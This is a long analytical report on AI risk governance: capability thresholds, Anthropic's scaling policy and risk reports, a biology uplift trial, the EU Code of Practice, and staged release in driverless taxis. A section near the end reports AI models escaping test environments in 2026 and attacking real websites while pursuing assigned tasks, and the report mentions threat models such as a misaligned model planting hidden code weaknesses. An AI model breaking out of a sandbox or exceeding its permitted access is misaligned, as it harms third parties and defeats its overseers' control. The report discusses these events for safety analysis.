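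It is better to decide whether to allow a learned model by asking whether there is a good alternative. A reactor can shut down when pressure reaches a written limit, so excluding learned models from that task sacrifices almost nothing. No one has a written rule for recognising pedestrians, so excluding learned models from driverless cars means leaving the driving to people, and human drivers also kill pedestrians. For driving, a learned detector with an independent monitor may be the safer choice, provided that its developer claims no more than the evidence supports.

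Aviation's present limit of level C falls between the two positions, but it depends on classifying each function correctly. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, the class that corresponds to level C. The draft standard would allow a learned component with an equally mistaken rating.

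## Thresholds and risk reports for general-purpose AI models

Engineers can rate a component's failures only if they know what the component is for. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed use, so its developer cannot list every way it might fail. Developers therefore base their safeguards on what the model can do.

### A test result in place of a probability

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, defined in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built its first safety policy around such thresholds in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as an "if-then" commitment. For example, if a model knew enough biology to help somebody make a weapon, the company would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. If it could not add them in time, it would pause development and deployment,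 according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Using a threshold does not require estimating how many people would try to make a weapon or how many would die. In this respect, a threshold works like an assurance level for aviation software.

The comparison does not hold for what triggers the safeguard. An aircraft manufacturer can work out what happens if the brakes fail, but an AI developer has to infer whether a model has reached the threshold from test scores, which can mislead. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, as its version log (Anthropic, 2026) records.

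A safety margin could allow for some of this. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not good enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. NASA had the same difficulty with K, but it had data from earlier rockets.

### What the biology tests leave open

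Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred specialists in the world.

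Quick tests measure only whether a model gives correct answers, which is the first of several steps that could lead to an epidemic. A person must also want to do harm, get past the developer's filters, obtain materials, turn the answers into work at a laboratory bench and avoid the police. The resulting pathogen must then spread.

Anthropic's models now pass most of those quick tests. The company concluded that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests were not strong evidence that it was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". In May 2025 it applied the safeguards for the lower threshold as a precaution. That is a sensible use of a threshold, since a filter does far less harm than a mistaken assurance. The ambiguity did more damage to Anthropic's hope that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Few were persuaded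 when it was unclear whether a threshold had been crossed.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on the second step comes from an experiment in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters, and everyone in both groups had four hours of training in using such models beforehand.

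For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone through five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in. The main outcome was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

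| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result, but they seemed to help people get further. The group with models did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. It did less well where the work required exact genetic sequences, because the models often got them wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

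So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even ten completions against five would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that models made a person about 1.3 times as likely to complete the central sequence, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4. The range includes no help, but it makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely for these novices and models.

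A study of tasks done on computers had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The models often did even better by themselves, so the novices were not using them to full effect. The two studies' results are compatible, because answering a question about a procedure takes less skill than carrying it out. A developer that had only the computer study would have overestimated how much a novice gains in the laboratory.

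### How little the trial settles

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of success without a model. On average, one group would succeed every 100 years. If models made success 1.3 times as likely, one would succeed every 77 years. Across the trial's range, the average runs from one success every 143 years to one every 42 years.

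But nobody knows the first two numbers. If there could be 10 to 1,000 such groups, each with a chance of success between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, the expected rate without the model is between one success in 10,000 years and one a year. The trial narrows one factor to within a factor of about three and a half, while the first two numbers leave the total uncertain by a factor of 10,000. The trial also cannot show whether models would encourage more groups to try.

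The ratio is still useful for a developer's own decision because it indicates roughly how much the model increases the risk, whatever the starting level. It cannot show that the resulting risk is acceptable.

Such trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, Anthropic had already written a risk report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says that more powerful models generally arrive before such studies end. Like the hospital's X-ray test after the scanners changed, each result then applies to an older system, but here the replacement is usually more capable. A trial that finds a large benefit remains useful because a later model will probably help at least as much, but one that finds little benefit loses its value much faster because a later model may help more.

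### Argued reports instead of fixed safeguards

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still current in December (Anthropic, 2026). It separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide measures unless others do too.

Under the industry-wide list, a developer that crosses a threshold should now "make a strong argument" that the danger is under control, rather than adopt a set of safeguards prescribed for that threshold. For the lower biology threshold, the developer should argue that neither ordinary use nor theft of the model would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

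Anthropic presents its own reasoning in risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers it considered, the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and explains why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. Two kinds of case call for more:

- If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board must approve the report as well. So must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.
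- Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and if the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the conclusion. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a version of the risk report with almost nothing removed. Their findings are public but do not bind the company.

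Anthropic's earlier promise to pause is now conditional. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic commits to delaying its own until it has a strong safety argument. It also commits to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In the more likely situation, where several companies are close in capability and some are careless, it does not commit to a delay but says it would strongly consider pausing.

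### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that no single company can achieve some safeguards alone. A RAND report on protecting models from theft described the highest level of security as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that an open change was more honest than defining its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply.

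The argument about other developers is the same as the marginal-risk argument, and it could lead every company to go ahead. Requiring board and Trust approval partly addresses this problem because it makes the company acknowledge when it is relying on the argument, but it does not limit how much risk the company can justify that way.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment (how far its aims match what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considers a general halt "infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation to slow development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest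 frontier model to address security*, reports that the company had also held back some releases until its misuse filters improved.

Delay is a real disadvantage in a close race, so these delays are some evidence that the policy is not only for show. But they are a poor substitute for a commitment, because outsiders can neither predict when the company will choose to pause nor check whether it should have paused.

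### Thresholds that move

Critics also object that Anthropic rewrites its thresholds as its models approach them. The higher biology threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. In May 2026 Anthropic changed this to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic stated in its August report that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out.

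Anthropic says the new wording matches the actual danger better. That may be right, since "significantly help" could describe a good textbook. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi accepts that rules should sometimes become more lenient, but argues that changing them should require much stronger justification when a model is about to cross a threshold. Otherwise an if-then commitment does little to constrain a developer, who can change the condition just before a model meets it.

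The threshold for automating AI research has changed even more often. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost. It also considers it met if the pace of progress doubles, AI plausibly causes much of the doubling, and the doubling looks likely to lead to still faster progress. The pace has doubled when models make two normal years' progress in one. For example, if they normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold.

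METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to check this. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR used figures in Anthropic's private August report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. No one can measure the pace of AI research to within 2 per cent, so the calculation could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

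On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a document for investors that the threshold had been met. It based this on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast is reasonable, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. But Anthropic has not published enough of the forecast for outsiders to assess it.

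The first policy would have required a pause if a model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. In the same situation, the present policy calls for ambitious security research, full records of AI development, closer checks on how models behave, and outside review of the risk reports. These measures are useful, but most take time to complete, and development continues in the meantime.

### What the risk reports have revealed

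Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues its case on misaligned models in numbered claims, much as a safety case does. One claim, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is the completeness claim from the chemical vessel's safety case, and it is just as hard to support. Anthropic considered eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code. thezvi rejects the claim because ruling out these eight gives little assurance about dangers that nobody listed.

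The report also treats risk as the probability of misalignment, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Nobody can measure these factors, so the report rates the risk in words. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it wanted to reflect greater uncertainty after recent incidents. The decision was cautious, but it also shows that the rating depends only loosely on the arguments.

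The most valuable disclosure was that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing flagged the problem.

Anthropic later used a model to search the exchanges, and it marked 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, but that other unknown gaps now seemed more likely.

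The February report did not cover the contractor platforms, and Anthropic has now corrected its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". The error arose because nobody had listed a route that lacked a layer of protection, not because an estimate was wrong. Under a rule that required only a test score and a filter, the company would have counted as compliant throughout. Anthropic found and published the failure, which is a point in favour of regular reports.

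METR (2026), an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but did not think the report's evidence established this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion on later tests and on the lack of any sign that the model had automated a whole field of research.

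Outside review has limits when the company controls what the public sees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's, but this is still an improvement because METR has less reason to be reassuring. When the August report appeared, the Trust had not requested an outside review of it.

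Some critics think that no report can justify what Anthropic is doing. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public statement about the company's risk-taking that gathered more than 1,000 signatures in November, some from Nobel laureates. Its organisers object, among other things, to the loss of the commitment to pause.

### The European Code of Practice

Frameworks for catastrophic risk began as voluntary policies, but California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish or follow one. The most detailed is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

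For each of these risks, the developer defines tiers in advance. The tiers must be measurable, be defined by what models can do, and include at least one that the developer's model has not yet reached. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability, a score, a place in a risk matrix or a description in words. Finally, the developer compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin for doubts about the tests, the safeguards and how the model might change. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead as planned.

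The Code therefore requires a decision even when a hazard has no defensible probability. Fixing the tiers beforehand should make it harder to move a threshold quietly, because a developer has to explain the change to the EU's AI Office. The Code is weaker on the acceptance level, which the developer chooses and justifies, whereas British regulators publish figures for what they consider unacceptable. It also sets no size for the safety margin, while NASA publishes suggested values for K. As a result, two developers with the same evidence could both follow the Code carefully and reach opposite decisions.

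### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. The table compares Anthropic's policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
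| Main thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research |
| After a crossing | The company's planned safeguards and an argued risk report | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | Stronger security, and a safety case before release |
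| If rivals are less careful | No promise to follow the industry-wide list alone | May relax its requirements, after saying so publicly | Treats the value of its safeguards as depending partly on wide adoption |

OpenAI's version stays closest to the original if-then idea, since each named level leads to a named requirement. Google DeepMind adds early-warning tests, meant to flag a model before it reaches the level of concern. Anthropic tried to express the same kind of safety margin as a sixfold buffer.

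All three allow for competitors in some way, so none sets an unconditional limit on risk. They also disagree about which risks to include. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks because it does not consider them catastrophic enough by themselves. thezvi finds the omission odd, and the events of summer 2026 make it harder to defend.

### Whether developers should set the limits at all

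In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make the more basic objection that AI companies now decide how much risk to accept from their own products. For nuclear and defence systems, they argue, societies made that decision through established risk analysis and public institutions. They call the companies' replacement of these older methods with loosely defined terms "safety revisionism", and argue that talk of an arms race and speculative dangers makes lower standards seem necessary. Their main concern is military use, where they want general-purpose models to meet the same standards as any other safety-critical system.

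One reply is that the older standards depend on a specific function, which a general-purpose model lacks. A limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to a particular function on a particular aircraft, and a model that answers a stranger's question about a virus has no equivalent. British nuclear regulators also do not use numerical estimates for deliberate attacks. Anthropic says that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

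Older industries have also been less successful at quantifying risk than the objection implies. Aviation does not assign failure rates to software, and the Reactor Safety Study probably underestimated the likelihood of core melts. Requiring a numerical risk estimate could produce an unreliable one.

These replies do not help a developer whose model goes into a weapon or a power station. The function is known in those cases, the established standards apply, and a good result on a biology threshold is irrelevant to whether the machine is safe. Khlaaf and West are right about these uses, and also right that the choice of acceptable risk is separate from the difficulty of measuring it. HSE sets limits for risks that its inspectors can estimate only roughly, and a government could do the same for AI, or at least decide which uses need its permission. Technical uncertainty is a reason for developers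 to supply the evidence, but not for them to decide how much danger other people must accept.

### When the tests did the harm

Testing can itself be dangerous, though threshold policies assume that danger begins with release or widespread use. During the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out to have escaped their test environments. Johnson reports that some had broken into real computer systems while trying to complete their assigned tasks. One target was Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

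In Anthropic's case, thezvi notes, a test gave models unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions, and in three of them a model attacked real websites. The company noticed only when OpenAI's problems prompted it to search its old records. The attack rate was about one in 47,000, so a check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including an attack. A short trial of the test would therefore probably have shown no attacks.

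STPA describes this kind of accident well. The testers were controllers whose process model was wrong, because they believed the environment was closed when it was open. The AI model didn't have to malfunction, since it was doing roughly what the test asked. The Chernobyl accident also happened during a safety test, and there too people had weakened the plant's normal protections to run the test.

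Tests of dangerous abilities need their own hazard analysis before they start. To find out whether a model can break into a network, evaluators have to let it try, often with its usual safeguards removed. The simplest protection is to run the test on a computer with no physical connection to anything outside, because this isolation still holds if a software setting is wrong. It also makes the test less realistic, since much of what these models do for users depends on the internet. Where evaluators need a connection, they can limit it to approved addresses, put an independent monitor on the traffic and give somebody the authority to stop the run.

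## Keeping a changing system in service

Some faults appear only in use, however carefully a developer tests a system. The developer can limit the harm by releasing the system in stages. The developer starts with few users or easy conditions, monitors the system, expands its use when it meets criteria written beforehand, and withdraws it if stated warning signs appear. Learned systems often change between stages, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

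### Starting small

Regulators allowed turbine-powered aircraft to fly far from a suitable airport only after early flights had built up experience with the engines. McCormick and colleagues recommend trying other new technology first where failure would do little harm, for example by flying a pilotless crop sprayer over a field kept clear of people. They also want designers to decide early what to measure in service and when a regulator should step in. Regulators had to step in with the Boeing 787 when its new lithium-ion batteries caught fire twice soon after the airliner entered service. The fleet stayed on the ground while Boeing reworked the design.

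A plan for an invented fleet of driverless vehicles, each running ten hours a day, might look like this:

| Stage | Exposure | Widen use when | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 vehicles in one district, by day | 10,000 hours pass without an injury and engineers have explained every near miss | The vehicle causes any injury |
| 2 | 200 vehicles across the city, by day | The injury rate over 100,000 hours is below that of human drivers | Injuries or near misses exceed a set number |
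| 3 | 1,000 vehicles at all hours | Not applicable | The same, with new limits for night driving |

Releasing an update in stages protects best against frequent faults. Suppose an update causes one accident in every 1,000 hours of driving, and each vehicle runs ten hours a day. If all 1,000 vehicles in a fleet received it together, there would be about ten accidents on the first day. If only 20 received it, there would be about one every five days, and the operator could withdraw the update after the first. A fault that causes one accident in 100,000 hours would cause about one every 500 days among those 20 vehicles, so it would probably reach the whole fleet before it was found. New rockets also failed most often on their early flights, when few people or payloads were at risk.

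The rule for withdrawal has to allow for chance. Suppose the operator tolerates one minor accident in 100,000 hours, which for the full fleet means one every ten days on average. A rule to stop after any accident would halt the service about three times a month. A rule to stop after four accidents in ten days would still have about an even chance of causing a false alarm over a year. If the accident rate quadrupled, this rule would have a 57 per cent chance of detecting the change in any ten-day period. The operator should choose the number of accidents that triggers withdrawal before release, because once the service is running, every alarm will cost money and somebody will have a reason to dismiss it.

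### Twenty-six releases in a year

The full fleet gathers 140,000 hours in a fortnight. If there are no failures in that time, the 3/T rule supports a failure rate below about 2 in 100,000 hours. A year without a failure gives 3.64 million hours and supports a rate below about 8 in 10 million. But if the developer changes the software every fortnight, those hours are spread across 26 different programs, 25 of which are no longer running. A release that fails on average once in 100,000 hours would have a one-in-four chance of getting through its fortnight without a failure.

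If the developer released only four times a year, each release would gather about 910,000 hours of operation, which could support a claim that the rate is below 3.3 per million hours. But repairs would reach the vehicles later, so known faults would stay in place longer while the developer gathered evidence about unknown ones.

Otherwise, the developer needs an argument that the old evidence still applies. The simplest argument is that the update did not affect the function in question. If engineers change only the passenger display, and the display cannot affect the brakes, the brakes' record still applies. This argument seldom works for a learned component, because retraining can change all of its weights at once.

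The developer can also replay recorded journeys through both versions and examine every case where the two would have acted differently. This can reveal worse behaviour in the new version before anyone drives with it. However, the recordings contain only situations the fleet has already met, and they cannot show how another driver would have reacted to a different decision.

The safety argument is stronger if safety depends mainly on an independent monitor that stays the same from release to release. The monitor's record then still applies to a new version, provided that version does not put the monitor in situations it has never faced. The developer must still check how often the monitor has to intervene with the new version. Interventions are much more common than accidents, so two weeks may be long enough to measure their frequency.

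A good record of past updates is weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, 26 releases without a dangerous fault show only that the chance of introducing one is below about 11 per cent per release. Even if only one update in 100 introduces a fault that causes an accident every 10,000 hours, updates add an average of one accident per million hours, which is more than the total accident rate that the year of driving seemed to support. An assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to combine confidence in these arguments with new mileage, but must first justify that confidence.

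### Approving changes in advance

Regulators cannot review every update from scratch, and developers cannot wait months to correct each mistake. Three instruments address both problems by settling part of the decision in advance.

| Instrument | What someone approves in advance | What forces a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Predetermined change control plan | Specific changes, with a method and pass mark for each | A significant change outside the plan, a failed test, or a change to the plan |
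| UL 4600 safety performance indicators | A safety case with thresholds attached to its claims | A measurement beyond its threshold, or a change that affects a claim |
| Dynamic safety case | An argument and the live measurements it depends on | A listed event, a scheduled date, or a measurement that contradicts an assumption |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, uses the first of these. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain, and the August 2025 version keeps the same structure. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

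The test results for the hospital's chest X-ray program stopped applying when the hospital replaced its scanners. A plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain the program for a new make of scanner. It might require the new version to find at least 95 per cent of pneumonias in fresh images from three hospitals, without doing worse on images from the old scanners. The manufacturer may install the new version under the plan only if it passes, and then records the change and tells users. The plan could not allow the manufacturer to make the program detect heart disease instead, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

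A fixed pass mark protects patients only if the manufacturer cannot keep testing models until one passes. Suppose a slightly inadequate model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests 20 such models on separate samples, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. If it reuses the same images instead, developers may gradually fit the model to them. A plan therefore needs rules on how many attempts the manufacturer may make and when it must collect new test data.

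The FDA also has a safeguard against gradual decline. Many devices reach the market because they are comparable to an earlier device. If that earlier device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer of a new device must generally compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, until the FDA has separately reviewed the changed version. This is similar to measuring every new product against the risk on a fixed date.

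The agency will consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, but suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on how far it can change. It recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The plans are therefore practical for retraining a narrow program but much less practical for a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot list what an update will alter.

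Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The study's researchers called this a possible missed opportunity but could not identify why so few manufacturers used the plans.

### Watching for claims that have become false

UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and lets the developer attach safety performance indicators to the claims in it. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold. For example, a developer might claim that its cars pass within a metre of a cyclist fewer than once in every 10,000 times they overtake one. If the cars do so more often, the claim is false, even if no cyclist has been hurt, and the developer has to find out why. The developer, not the standard,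 sets the thresholds, and an independent assessor examines the safety case.

An indicator can give a warning before the first accident. Suppose that an update to the invented fleet causes one extra accident in 100,000 hours, and 100 extra episodes of hard braking for each extra accident. Hard braking normally happens once in 100 hours, or 100 times a day across the fleet, and the update adds ten episodes a day. After four days the total would be about 440 instead of 400, just enough to stand out from chance variation. The first extra accident would happen after ten days on average. With only 20 vehicles, the increase in braking would take about 200 days to stand out, so the early stages of a release need indicators that occur even more often.

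The indicator must also continue to reflect danger. An update that made cars brake less readily would improve the indicator while making the cars more dangerous. Uber made such a change when it decided to delay hard braking in its test cars.

A dynamic safety case extends the idea from individual thresholds to the whole argument. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, propose measuring the surroundings, the way people use the system, the system's own behaviour, and the safety case itself. An unexpected number of cyclists at night might contradict an assumption about the surroundings. More frequent interventions by human operators might mean conditions have changed. The developer sets in advance how often it will review the argument and which events will trigger an earlier review. After a review, it can collect more evidence, change the software, or narrow the operating domain,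 for instance by keeping the cars off certain roads after dark.

Regulators would receive some of the same measurements. The regulator would deal with a single manufacturer whose vehicles did worse than expected, but if every manufacturer had the same problem, the requirements themselves might be wrong. Regulators would learn slowly from accident counts alone. Burton and McDermid mention a target of one hazardous event in 10 million hours, and the invented fleet would have to run for more than eight years without such an event to show that it met this target. They want earlier warning signs but concede that engineers may recognise some of these only after something has gone wrong.

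Lee and colleagues propose connecting claims to live measurements automatically and storing each checked version of the safety case, so that auditors can trace what changed. Anthropic's reporting cycle of three to six months is a slower version of this. With automation, a measurement can stop arriving without anyone noticing. Logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms was off for eleven months, and a display that treated missing data as normal would have shown no problem.

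### Waymo's expansion

Driverless taxis are the largest public trial of staged release for learned components in a dangerous task. Waymo opened a service without human drivers to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2023) reported that, in their first million miles without a driver, its cars had two collisions of the kind people would normally report to the police. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, and by the end of June the total was 271.3 million.

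Waymo's first million miles were too few to show whether its cars avoided serious injuries better than human drivers. Human drivers in the same places have about 0.2 serious crashes in that distance, so a car no better than a human driver would most likely have had none. Waymo needed other grounds for expanding, and it checks each software release against its acceptance criteria before use. It also simulated past fatal crashes in an Arizona suburb with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

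The latest comparison, which Waymo publishes on its website, covers all the miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

These differences are large, and outside researchers can check them against crash reports that the company must file with the federal road safety regulator. The first row is based on few events: Waymo's cars were in about three serious crashes where human drivers would have been in 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85 and 99 per cent, and even 85 per cent would be a substantial improvement.

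### What the comparison leaves open

The figures exclude motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and the cities in the comparison get almost no snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results therefore support expanding to similar streets better than they support expanding to a snowy city or a country road.

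The human figures are averages for all drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where it drives, but not for the time of day. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly accounts for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims. No suitable public data exist for comparing Waymo with professional taxi drivers, whom it is most likely to replace.

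Some differences in counting probably make Waymo look worse in the comparison. People do not report every crash to the police, and the figures for human drivers are not corrected for this in the case of serious injuries and airbag deployments. But the comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have helped cause without being touched.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed cars that had killed nobody and did not change. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. This is a fair way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the newest release.

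Suppose Waymo replaced its software every two weeks while driving 4 million miles a week. A release only as safe as a human driver would have nearly a one in five chance of causing no serious crash before it was replaced. But it would probably cause about 30 injury crashes instead of the usual five or six, so Waymo would detect the problem much sooner by tracking less severe crashes.

### Recalls and the Cruise suspension

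Waymo has also had to correct faults in service. Under American law, repairing a safety defect counts as a recall even if the company sends the repair to its cars over the internet. Waymo's first recall followed an incident in Phoenix in December 2023, when two of its cars, minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck as a tow truck pulled it at an odd angle. Both cars had the same systematic fault, which made them wrongly predict where the pickup would go.

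Later recalls followed a collision with a utility pole in 2024 and, in 2025, a series of collisions with gates and chains. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. After the company said it had updated the software, the Austin school district reported five more cases and asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the beginning and end of the day until the problem was solved. A table of crashes would not have revealed this fault, because the cars had not hit anyone. An indicator counting illegal passes could have triggered a narrower operating domain immediately.

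Cruise, a competitor owned mainly by General Motors, had a withdrawal imposed on it from outside. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but still hit her. The taxi's software then misjudged the kind of collision and pulled over to the side of the road. This was meant to be the safe response to a crash, but the pedestrian was underneath the car, and the taxi dragged her about six metres.

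California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Regulators complained that Cruise had at first failed to disclose the dragging. The company stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. It never restarted that service, and General Motors ended its funding in December 2024.

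One crash is weak evidence about an accident rate, but it can be enough to show that a safety argument is wrong. Here the argument assumed that pulling over was a safe state, and the crash refuted it. The operator's honesty also matters, because a regulator that depends on a company's data has good reason to stop the company from operating once it can no longer trust those data, whatever the accident rate appears to be.

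### Where staged release does not work

Staged release assumes that the first failures will be small enough to accept and learn from. This is reasonable for a driverless taxi that might scrape a gate, but not for an AI model that could help somebody start an epidemic. Giving only 1 per cent of users access to such a model makes misuse less likely, but a single successful misuse could be as destructive as one after a full release. The developer therefore needs strong safeguards before the first stage, and a first stage without incident would be weak evidence that they work.

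The method also depends on seeing harm soon after it happens. Suppose a system's use doubles every year and the illness it causes takes five years to appear. By the time the first users fall ill, 32 times as many people will be using it. A model might also write programs with security weaknesses that attackers discover only years later, and withdrawing the model would not repair the programs. In such cases waiting for complaints would take too long, so a developer has to search for early signs of damage, for example by having specialists examine a sample of the programs each week.

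Withdrawing a system is sometimes impossible. A taxi company can stop the cars it owns, and a hospital can return to an earlier version of its software, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot remove the copies people have downloaded, even if it issues a better version. Before publishing, the developer can still release the model in stages, giving access through its own computers first to outside testers and then to paying customers. Publication should come last, because after that the developer can no longer respond to a warning by withdrawing the model.

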